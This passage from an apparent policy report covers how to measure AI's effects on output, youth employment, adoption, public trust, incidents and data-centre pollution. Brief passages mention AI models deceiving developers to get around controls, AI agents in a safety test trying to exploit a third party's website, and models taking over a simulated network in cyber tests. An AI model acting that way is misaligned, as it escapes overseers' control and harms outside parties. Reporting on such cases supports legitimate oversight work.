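Brookings proposes a faster measure, an index of how intensively each industry and region uses generative AI. Providers already count the tokens their models process. They would convert these counts to a common unit, remove anything that identified a customer, and report totals. The index would help show whether AI caused a rise in productivity, because AI is a more likely cause where its use is also rising. It would be a poor measure of output, because newer models often use more tokens for the same task, and the index could rise sharply while people got no more work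 done. Its designers would have to adjust for this regularly, much as statisticians adjust prices for quality.

For the longer term, Brookings wants the accounts to separate AI chips and data centres from other investment, record AI as an input that industries buy, and cover unpaid work at home. It also wants a supplementary account to subtract hidden costs, such as data breaches and lost privacy, so that the total doesn't include only benefits.

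Coyle and John Poquiz would look beyond GDP to the energy and data that AI uses, shifts in the labour market, the adoption of AI agents, changes in the mix of industries and in how firms organise themselves, and how people spend their time. Time use is the most promising addition for measuring output. It would capture the tax return prepared at home, which GDP counts as a loss, and show whether people who save an hour with AI at work produce more in that hour or spend it checking the AI's results. Coyle acknowledges that few of these measures exist yet.

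The last proposal, GDP-B, is another project of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. It aims to put a dollar value on benefits to consumers that GDP omits, including those from free services. Researchers in this field typically ask people how much money they would accept to go without a service for a month. If someone would need at least $30 to give up a free chatbot, they get $30 of benefit from it each month, none of which is counted in GDP. People would accept less to give up one chatbot if another were available free. The tracker's researchers plan to use GDP-B to restore the test of unmeasured productivity growth that they had to drop.

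Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives some idea of the size of the gap. It estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year in benefits from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, or a little over half a percent of American GDP. Even if all of this appeared after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, it would have added less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. Growth figures could therefore miss a modest improvement in living standards from free services, but nothing close to a singularity.

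## Measuring effects on jobs and the spread of AI use

A labour ministry needs early warning if firms stop hiring beginners for work that AI does well, but no official statistic records why a firm hired fewer people. Researchers therefore infer AI's effect by comparing occupations where AI could do much of the work with those where it could do little.

### Scoring occupations for exposure

The comparison starts with an exposure score for each occupation. In 2024 Eloundou and colleagues published scores that treat a job as a list of tasks. As Meng and Chen (2026) explain in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need additional software to do so. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four that count fully and four that count half,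 has a score of (4 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.6.

This score describes what a model could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The Anthropic Economic Index instead measures actual use, though only by one company's customers. It counts the tasks that people bring to Claude and separates automation, in which users hand over a whole task, from augmentation, in which they work on it with the model.

### The Canaries study

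The best-known application of these scores is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They studied firms that appear in ADP's payroll records every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and together employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They ranked occupations by exposure, divided the ranking into fifths, split the workers by age, and tracked each group's headcount from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

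Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Since 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81, young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The 19% is a difference between two groups, not a count of lost jobs. It would be the same if employment had stayed flat in the exposed occupations and grown by 23% in the others. The two most exposed fifths of occupations employed about 57% of this age group, and falling employment there reduced the group's total employment by six percentage points. Growth in other occupations added back about four, so the total fell by 2%. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth.

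The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, while departures did not increase. Base pay hardly changed. Employment fell most where people use Claude to automate tasks, and the researchers found no similar decline where people mostly use it to assist their own work.

The definition of the headline figure has changed between versions of the study. In an earlier version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a 16% decline after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. The current 19% is not adjusted in this way. On the new measure the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four points in about a year. The adjusted estimates are still in the same direction, but Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that these estimates have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

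The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the main results every month on its Canaries dashboard. The October 2026 update gives growth rates for men and women aged 22 to 25.

| Group and period | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, yearly average since November 2022 | −4.5% | +1.3% | 5.8 points |
| Women, past year | −5.4% | −3.6% | 1.8 points |
| Men, yearly average since November 2022 | −2.5% | +2.7% | 5.2 points |
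| Men, past year | −3.1% | +1.1% | 4.2 points |

Young people's jobs that are exposed to AI are disappearing faster than before, but the difference in growth between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs has been smaller over the past year than on average since 2022. It has been smaller because employment in the least exposed jobs has weakened too, especially for young women. Something besides AI may now be holding back the hiring of young people. But the least exposed fifth accounts for only about 6% of employment in the sample, so its growth rate could be erratic.

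### Other explanations for the gap

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the shortfall for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with the least exposed fifth, stayed at 18 points. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. This is good evidence that interest rates don't explain the gap, but it is incomplete because the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, while exposed jobs are mostly office jobs.

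Firms may also have hired too many office workers during the pandemic and then cut back, but that would explain only part of the decline. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had returned relative employment to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022, and a simple correction should have stopped there. The timing doesn't fit AI perfectly either. According to the dashboard, with the broadest set of controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and other causes probably explain the earlier part.

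The choice of exposure score makes little difference, since employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth falls by 10% to 13% under each of five alternative scores. But all of these scores are meant to identify work that AI can do, much of which is office work, so anything else that hurt young office workers could produce the same result under every score.

Education is the most serious of these problems. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this cuts the 18-point shortfall to 9. In a second sample, the adjustment cuts the shortfall from 19 points to 6, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may have its effect through education, because language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. If so, the adjustment removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. If graduates'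 prospects worsened for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the adjustment is right. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, so quoting the range is safer than quoting the larger number.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP sample but 2 in the Census Bureau's national American Community Survey. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The decline for young office workers therefore looks real, but its size in the whole economy is uncertain.

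Meng and Chen looked for the same pattern in earlier downturns. They measured how far young workers in exposed industries fell behind young workers elsewhere, then subtracted the same comparison for older workers. In official hiring records up to the end of 2025, they found a relative decline of about 16%. The declines after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 were about 15% and 18%, which weakens the case that the recent pattern is specific to AI. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier episodes, which they haven't clearly done this time, and the recent fall is unusually large for a period without a recession. Their estimate from a separate household survey ranges from 2% to 12%, depending on how they combine the data.

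### Studies that find little or no effect

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates look for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise sharply compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young workers without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking, but this broader measure did not show an increase either.

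This study and the Canaries study could both be right. If a graduate can't find a software job and becomes a home health aide instead, employment falls in an exposed occupation but unemployment doesn't rise. The ADP figures fit this account, since employment grew in less exposed occupations as it fell in exposed ones. A ministry can use the unemployment rate to see whether young people are out of work, and the Canaries gap to see whether they are losing access to particular careers.

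A Danish study fits less well with AI as the cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but that changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged staff to use AI. If AI caused the pattern, the pattern should be stronger at firms that encourage AI use. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger did find a difference between firms in the United States, where junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not.

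### How many people and firms use AI

Better data on who uses AI would help to resolve such disagreements. Estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 ranged from 9% to 78%, according to *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026), a report for the Economic Innovation Group, an American policy research organisation. The table shows some of the results Goldschlag collected, from the Census Bureau; Yotzov and colleagues; Ramp; the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming; and the pollsters Pew and Gallup.

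| Source and date | What counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, September 2025 | The firm uses AI to produce goods or services | 10% |
| Census Bureau, November 2025 | The firm uses AI in any business function | 17% |
| Ramp, February 2026 | The firm pays for AI products | 48% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, US firms | The firm uses language models to generate text | 54% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, US firms | The firm uses any AI-related technology, including robotics | 78% |
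| Bick and colleagues, late 2024 | The worker used generative AI at work in the past week | 27% |
| Pew, 2025 | The worker uses AI at work | 21% |
| Gallup, 2025 | The worker uses AI at work | 19% |

Much of the difference between estimates comes from how questions are worded, and not only in the Census figures. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues gave answers 24 points apart to two questions in the same survey. Estimates also depend on who is counted and what they know. Only 10% to 15% of firms respond to the Census survey, Ramp's customers are not typical businesses, and some workers don't realise that their software contains AI.

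Surveys can even disagree about whether AI use is rising or falling. Pew and Gallup both recorded more workers using AI in 2025 than in 2024. Hartley and colleagues put the share at 30% in December 2024 and 36% a year later, according to Goldschlag, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite 46% from the same team for the summer between. The three figures show a rise of 16 points followed by a fall of ten. Workers may have lost interest, or the team may have changed its sample or method. Question wording can also produce opposite trends, because the share of a group who have ever used AI at work cannot fall, even if fewer of them used it last week.

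A count of AI users also leaves out how much they use it. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week. In the first year, 20 of them use AI for ten hours a week each. In the second year, the firm gives everyone access, and 50 use it for two hours a week each.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at all | 20% | 50% |
| Hours spent using AI | 200 of 4,000 | 100 of 4,000 |
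| Share of working hours | 5% | 2.5% |

The first measure shows AI use more than doubling and the second shows it halving. Real figures show a similar contrast. Bick and colleagues found that 27% of workers used generative AI in a given week, but that it saved only 1.4% of all working hours. If users work average hours, each saved about 5% of their time, or two hours in a 40-hour week. Hours are better for predicting effects on jobs, but they too will become misleading as AI agents improve, because an employee who hands a day's work to an agent may spend only ten minutes using AI.

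### Asking employers about layoffs

Governments have also asked employers whether AI caused their layoffs. American employers must give advance notice of many mass layoffs, and in March 2025 New York added a checkbox to its notice form. Employers tick it if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and must then name the technology. According to the National Law Review, more than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation.

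Companies are far more willing to mention AI outside their filings to state governments. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports figures from Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts. It counted 54,694 cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2025 and 142,393, or 21% of all cuts, in the same months of 2026. A company may want investors to hear that AI is making it efficient, but may not want to tell a state government that AI is replacing people. Neither the state filings nor Challenger's figures are therefore a reliable count, and a rise in Challenger's figures may partly reflect a change in what companies find it useful to say.

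Three states now require some disclosure of AI's role in layoffs, according to Giella. California's governor signed that state's version on 30 September 2026, and the disclosure requirement begins on 1 January. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the law does not change the penalties or the size of layoff that requires notice. KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* questions whether employers will admit to replacing workers with AI.

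These forms would not be a good measure even if every firm filled them in honestly. If the Canaries study is right, firms are adjusting mostly by hiring fewer beginners, which produces no layoff notices. New York's legislature has passed a bill that could partly fix this. It would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate press release *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

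Goldschlag points to two proposals in Congress, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Both would combine federal work on measuring AI in a research hub, which could improve the data but would not by itself make employers report anything. Separately, a bipartisan group of senators has asked statistical agencies to collect figures on the hires, job postings and layoffs that result directly from a firm's use of AI.

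### Proposals for better official data

In June 2026 the Economic Innovation Group published eleven recommendations, most of which would extend surveys and records that the government already has.

| Gap in current data | What Goldschlag recommends |
|---|---|
| Detailed questions about firms' AI use appear only every few years | Ask them every year in the Annual Business Survey, and more often in supplements to the biweekly Census survey |
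| The main monthly household survey has no questions about AI | Add questions about use at work and at home |
| No official survey counts hires and layoffs due to AI | Ask firms in the monthly survey of job openings and turnover |
| Official quarterly hiring records lack occupations | Add them from tax returns or state unemployment insurance records |
| Those records arrive about nine months late | Combine them with the national directory of new hires, to which employers report within 20 days |
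| Exposure scores only estimate which workers AI affects | Link firms' survey answers about AI to records of their employees |
| AI companies hold detailed usage data in different forms | Standardise the data, and share more of it with statistical agencies |
| Data on AI start-ups and new graduates are patchy | Expand existing projects that identify such start-ups and follow graduates into work |
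| Published tables cannot establish causes | Fund more research on the underlying individual records |

Linking data on firms' AI use to their employees' records would do most to settle the argument over the Canaries study, especially if the records included occupations. Researchers could then check whether young workers fare worse at firms that use AI, instead of relying on what a model could do in theory. But firms don't adopt AI at random. If fast-growing firms adopt it first, AI will appear to create jobs, so researchers would have to compare firms that were growing at similar rates before adoption.

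Asking firms how many jobs AI added or removed would be quicker, but Goldschlag expects the answers to become less useful over time. A firm that has just installed a chatbot may know which jobs it replaced, but after several years of reorganising around AI, its managers will find it much harder to say how many people they would have employed without it. In the Census Bureau's latest supplement on AI, more than 95% of firms reported no effect on their employment, and the rest were split about equally between increases and decreases.

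## Measuring social effects and safety incidents

Payroll records can show that employment is falling among young programmers, but not that people confide in chatbots, trust them more than they trust their politicians, or lose their savings to voice-cloning scams. Researchers measure effects like these by surveying the public or collecting reports of harm. Both methods are cheap enough to repeat regularly, but changes in the numbers are often hard to interpret.

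### The Global Pulse

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI from around the world, created the Global Pulse, a set of survey questions it repeats every two months. As Jackson explains in *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators*, the questions cover how far AI has spread, how much people trust it and how they expect it to change their lives. Some track riskier uses: whether employers expect staff to use AI, whether people seek personal advice from it, and whether AI agents act without human oversight.

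Respondents rate their trust in various people and organisations by how far they believe each would act in their best interest. In the first results, chatbots came second, behind family doctors and ahead of faith leaders, civil servants and elected representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* also ranks public research institutions above chatbots. That may only be because the later list was longer, so the share of people who trust chatbots is a safer indicator than their rank.

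The project asks the same kinds of question in its Global Dialogues, surveys that it also runs every other month. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* summarises the first seven rounds, which reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Its *Built on Shared Knowledge* covers the eighth, which reached 1,041 people in 64 countries.

| Respondents who… | Share | Rounds |
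|---|---|---|
| Trust AI chatbots | 55% | 1–7 |
| Trust AI companies | About 34% | 1–7 |
| Use AI for emotional support at least monthly | 67% | 1–7 |
| Use AI for emotional support daily | 15% | 1–7 |
| Trust their government to do what is right | 27% | 8 |
| Think AI would decide better than elected governments about AI's impact on their lives | 38% (28% disagree) | 8 |
| Know someone who has lost a job to automation | About 60% | 8 |

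The consultancy EY (2026) surveyed more than 18,000 adults in 23 markets, and 16% said they had used AI systems that act without human intervention. Respondents may have interpreted that phrase in different ways, since it could describe an agent that books flights or a filter that deletes spam.

The Global Dialogues don't reach a cross-section of humanity. The project recruited the eighth round through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67% of respondents were under 35. The project describes this round as "not a nationally representative opinion poll", although its summary of the earlier rounds calls their sample representative. The first description is safer, because the 1,041 respondents came from 64 countries, an average of 16 per country. That gives a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, which is too large to track opinion in a typical country.

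### What repeated surveys can show

Repeating a survey fixes some of these problems. If Prolific's users are always 20 points more likely than other people to use AI at work, every result will be too high, but the change from one round to the next could still be right. This works only if the questions and the recruitment stay the same, and if the change is larger than chance would produce. The share of respondents who believed that AI would make good jobs harder to find was 55% in the first seven rounds and 60% in the eighth. With about a thousand people in each round, chance can easily produce a difference of four points, so the rise is weak evidence that people have become more worried. Several more rounds at 60% or above would be much stronger evidence.

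Jackson suggests using such a series to anticipate political conflict. Even respondents who think they will probably lose their job expect AI to improve the cost of living and their free time. If people then find that AI has not made life better, the gap between expectation and experience could be an early sign of conflict. People's beliefs about AI affect how they vote, so the series would be useful for this purpose even if those beliefs are wrong.

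Surveys are much less useful for finding out what AI has caused. Suppose loneliness rises over the same years as the use of chatbots for emotional support. AI could be making people lonelier, lonely people could be turning to AI, or something else, such as working from home, could be causing both. Asking people directly about the cause doesn't help much. In the Global Dialogues, 44.5% said they felt more certain of their beliefs after interacting with AI, and 4.8% felt less certain, but people might also become more certain after talking to a friend. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to discuss a belief with either a chatbot or a person.

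Answers to the question about lost jobs can give a misleading picture of how many jobs have been lost. Suppose 50 people in a town of 10,000 have lost their jobs to automation. If each of them is known to a different group of 120 neighbours, 6,000 residents, or 60%, know someone who has lost a job to automation, although only 0.5% of the town has lost one. Respondents must also judge for themselves whether automation was the reason. The figure is a useful measure of how visible job losses are, but a labour ministry should not use it to estimate how many there have been.

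### Who tests for social effects

People can only report the effects they notice, and few would notice that a model performs worse for speakers of one dialect or how much carbon dioxide its training released. So somebody has to measure these effects and publish the results. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. It also drew on interviews with ten people who work for developers.

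Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 if it had nothing on the subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret.

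Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject. A study that didn't cover a subject would not have turned up, whereas a developer's report scored 0 for every subject it left out. This problem doesn't affect the trend among developers, whose average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. These averages cover only 4 and 11 models, but scores also fell within individual companies. One interviewee said companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything".

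Outsiders can fill only some of the gaps. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias, but only the developer knows how much electricity a training run used, or how many people labelled the data and in which countries. Only 8% of the developers' reports mentioned these workers' conditions, and outsiders published almost nothing about them. A legal duty to disclose such facts might solve this. More funding for independent research would not, because researchers would still lack the basic facts. One interviewee said evaluations often go ahead only if they help to sell the product, affect business results or are compulsory.

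Better reporting on these seven subjects would still not show how AI affects society. Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail the reports gave, not the quality of the tests, and covered only properties of models that developers can test before release. They left out effects that depend on how people use a model, such as changes in trust or inequality. Research on AI ethics has a similar bias. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 papers and found that about 90% concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. Most of the measures assessed the model or its output. Few papers explained how a bad score related to harm people experienced, or what score should lead a developer to change the system.

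### How the incident databases work

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether AI was involved closely enough to include it. Stanford HAI considers this method slower but more reliable than automated collection, and notes that it favours English-language media and high-profile cases. The database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%.

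It has grown faster since then. Each new case gets the next number, so the numbers show roughly how many cases the editors add.

| Period | New incident numbers |
|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | About 210 |

By 15 November 2026, the highest number on the front page of the AI Incident Database was 1828.

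The OECD's monitor relies on software and covers news in many languages. It includes incidents, in which AI led directly or indirectly to harm, and hazards, in which it could plausibly do so. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the main steps.

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day involve AI.
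2. A small language model discards events that seem to involve neither harm nor risk, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. The software finds the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event is a duplicate.

On 2 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, up from about 18,935 three weeks earlier, an increase of nearly 30 a day. That is more than ten times the pace of the AI Incident Database, mostly because the two use different rules for what to include and different methods for finding incidents.

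### Why a count can mislead

The number of recorded incidents depends heavily on who is looking for them. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026), an editor of the database, describes searching Kosovo's local press after reports of faked videos around an election there, then working backwards through older coverage. About 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The same batch includes events from as far back as 2020, so a rise in the number of incidents added in a quarter doesn't necessarily mean that AI safety worsened in that quarter.

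Automated collection does not rely on an editor to choose incidents, but it still depends on what the press chooses to cover. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some themes have a growing share of coverage, some an intermittent share and some a declining one. A theme's share can decline because the harm has become less common or because the press has lost interest in it. The software is also likely to count an article that appears more than four days after an event as a separate event, so a long court case may enter the total several times.

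Adding up these cases treats them as equally serious. The AI Incident Database gives one number each to a system that skipped and mispronounced graduates' names at a college ceremony in Arizona and to a Taiwanese gang accused of using voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least $28 million. The OECD's headline total also includes warnings. Its entries for 2 December include both a break-in at an internet provider, in which attackers used AI to reach customers' data, and Elon Musk's remark that AI could lead to human extinction. The monitor labels the remark a hazard, so users can filter it out.

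A count of incidents also doesn't adjust for how much people use AI. Suppose the press reports 200 incidents one year and 360 the next, while use grows from one billion to three billion tasks. Incidents have risen by 80%, but the rate has fallen by 40%, from 200 per billion tasks to 120.

Even the rate may be wrong, because journalists don't report every case. The next table uses the same 200 and 360 reports, on the assumption that journalists covered 10% of real cases in the first year.

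| Share of cases reported in year 2 | Real cases, year 1 to year 2 | Cases per billion tasks | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 to 3,600 | 2,000 to 1,200 | −40% |
| 20% | 2,000 to 1,800 | 2,000 to 600 | −70% |
| 5% | 2,000 to 7,200 | 2,000 to 2,400 | +20% |

Because the incident count doesn't measure changes in journalists' interest in AI, the technology could have become much safer than the count suggests if their interest grew, or more dangerous if it fell.

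The OECD tries to correct for press attention by publishing incidents as a share of all AI news, and says this share has fallen. But a boom in AI investment produces more AI news, which lowers the share even if harm stays the same. A better approach is to choose one kind of harm for which someone records both the cases and the amount of use. Robotaxi collisions per million miles would qualify, since the vehicles log every mile and a collision is hard to hide. For fraud, victim surveys could ask a random sample of people whether they have lost money to a cloned voice. These surveys would not depend on press coverage, though some victims would not know that the voice was fake.

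The total number of cases still matters more than the rate to hospital managers and the police, because they have to deal with 3,600 victims instead of 2,000 whether or not each use of AI has become safer.

### What the reporting laws will reveal

Journalists can't report what happens inside an AI company unless someone tells them, so California and New York require developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report an incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). From 1 January 2027, New York will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

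California's law, as enacted, defines an incident narrowly. It covers death or injury that results when someone steals or tampers with a model or when its developer loses control of it. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The deception cases are the most valuable to a risk body because they give warning before anyone gets hurt and outsiders would rarely hear of them otherwise.

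Most of the harm in the incident databases falls outside this definition. Of the 148 cases from May to July, the largest groups were scams and impersonation (27) and political influence operations (25). Some striking near misses may not count either. In late October 2026, AI agents tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch AI's website while another firm was testing their safety. This incident may not count because California's law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, and because the agents targeted a third party rather than their developer. The public knows about it because Epoch AI published a report.

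California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. The totals will probably be small, which will make them hard to interpret. If developers had two such incidents a year on average, chance would produce a year with none about one time in seven, and a year with four or more about as often. The reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly will have less to report. New York's layoff notices, on which no company blamed AI in roughly the first year, are another reason not to treat a zero as good news.

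The reports will be more useful as individual cases than as a statistic. A regulator could use one detailed account of how a model escaped its controls to find out which safeguard failed and whether other companies rely on the same one, but couldn't learn either from a yearly total.

### Testing for harm that has not happened

If the first serious incident might be a disaster, a risk body can't wait for it and must instead test whether AI systems are able to cause the harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does this for cyberattacks by giving AI agents a simulated company network and recording whether they can take it over. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the institute's most difficult network in every completed run without human help. No model had beaten even a small,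 weakly defended network until April of that year.

These results come from a controlled experiment, so they don't depend on what journalists notice or what companies admit. They are also available before any harm occurs. But they only measure what a model can do under particular conditions, not how often anyone will use it that way. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start.

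Equally capable models can cause very different amounts of harm. Suppose criminals try to use a capable model for 10,000 attacks a year. The developer's safeguards block 99% of the attempts, and the targets' own defences stop 90% of the rest, which leaves 10 successful attacks. Now suppose another company releases an equally capable model that anyone can download, and criminals remove its safeguards. The targets' defences would still stop 90% of the same 10,000 attempts, but 1,000 would succeed, even though both models would get the same score on the institute's test.

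Test results and incident counts are therefore more informative together. If test scores rise sharply but successful attacks do not, safeguards and defences may be holding, or criminals may not have started using the new models yet. A risk body should not relax until it knows which explanation is right. It cannot determine that from the scores and counts alone, and would also need to know who has access to the models and how well prepared the likely targets are.

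The best models now succeed in every completed run, so the institute needs a harder network. Until it has one, it could track the cost of a successful break-in, which can keep falling after the success rate reaches 100%.

### Society's capacity to cope

The harm from a given AI system also depends on how prepared society is. In 2025, Gandhi and colleagues proposed measuring this preparedness with the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which they tried out on Australia. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) explains the framework's three parts. Vulnerability means the background conditions that make a society more susceptible to a risk. Coping capacity is the ability to absorb and recover from a shock soon after it happens. Adaptive capacity is the longer-term ability to plan for risks and reduce them.

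Simons and colleagues adapted the framework to companies that supply AI agents, and drew up 16 indicators.

| Part of the framework | Number of indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 4 | How widely customers use the agents, and what the agents may do without approval |
| Coping capacity | 4 | Ways to halt an agent, and procedures to repair the harm it causes |
| Adaptive capacity | 8 | Testing by outsiders, public reporting of incidents, and tools for defence against cyberattacks |

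Researchers tried the indicators on Microsoft by searching 21 of its public documents for 306 keywords and reading the matches. Coverage was strongest on topics where safety also supports sales, such as security products and systems for identifying each agent. Coverage was weaker on firm limits, emergency shutdown, compensation for people harmed and disclosure of incidents.

The exercise also shows that counting mentions would be a poor indicator, because a company can write about a subject at length without committing itself to anything. Risk thresholds produced 25 relevant excerpts, more than any other subject, yet commitments to fixed limits were among the weak points. Simons and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what Microsoft discloses, not what it does, and that nobody has shown that companies with better coverage have fewer or milder incidents. They suggest using incident databases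 to check for such a link.

For a government, measures of performance would be more convincing than documents. It could record how many days hospitals take to restore their systems after a cyberattack, or the share of essential services that install an urgent security update within a week. If ten hospitals are attacked in a year and each takes 20 days to recover, patients lose 200 hospital-days of normal service. Cutting the recovery time to two days reduces the loss to 20 hospital-days, even with the same number of attacks. Hospitals can collect these figures without knowing whether the attackers used AI, which victims often can't establish.

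## Estimating one external cost: data-centre power and water

The harm from generating electricity for data centres is probably the easiest of AI's external costs to estimate. Utilities meter the power, power plants report most of their emissions, and epidemiologists have studied the effects of air pollution for decades. The standard procedure has five steps.

1. Define the activity, for example a year's electricity use by the data centres in one state.
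2. Trace its physical effect, from the power plant's chimney to the air people breathe.
3. Compare this with the counterfactual, the pollution that would have occurred without the activity.
4. Put a money value on each unit of harm.
5. Add up the harm over everyone affected and every year in which it occurs.

Each step involves a choice that changes the answer. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) provides most of the figures needed to work through the steps for one terawatt-hour (TWh) of electricity used by data centres in Ohio. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what 95,000 American homes use in a year.

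### One terawatt-hour in Ohio

The example counts only the harm from generating the electricity, not from making the chips, constructing the building or running backup diesel generators. Fixing the amount at one terawatt-hour avoids an uncertainty in national totals. Muller had no meter readings for the country's 2,800 or so data centres, so the study estimates their consumption from their capacity, assuming that they use 55% of it on average. If they used 75%, the estimate of national damage for 2025 would rise from $24.6 billion to $33.6 billion.

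The physical effect depends on which power plants supply the region. Muller divides each grid region's emissions by all the electricity it generates, including nuclear and renewable power. The results for Ohio imply about 0.52 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. A hypothetical mix of 30% coal, 50% gas and 20% nuclear or renewables would emit about that much if coal produced one ton per megawatt-hour and gas 0.4.

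A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, but the harm from fine particles depends on who lives downwind. Muller's model estimates how much the emissions raise the concentration of particles in each county, and then how many people die as a result:

Extra deaths = population × usual death rate × (1 − e^(−β × extra pollution))

Here β is how steeply the death rate rises with pollution. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a low value of 0.00639 and a high one of 0.01133. In a county of a million people where 1% die each year, an extra 0.01 micrograms of particles per cubic metre would cause 0.64 deaths a year with the low value and 1.13 with the high one. The choice of β alone can therefore nearly double the estimate.

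It is harder to estimate what emissions would have been without the data centres. Muller assigns data centres the average emissions of all the power in their region. But if they had not used the extra terawatt-hour, the grid operator would have turned down particular plants, probably not nuclear ones. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) distinguishes this marginal emission rate, the change in emissions when demand rises, from the average rate. With the illustrative figures above, the carbon damage would be about a quarter lower than Muller's estimate if the operator had turned down only gas plants, and nearly twice as high as that estimate if it had turned down only coal plants.

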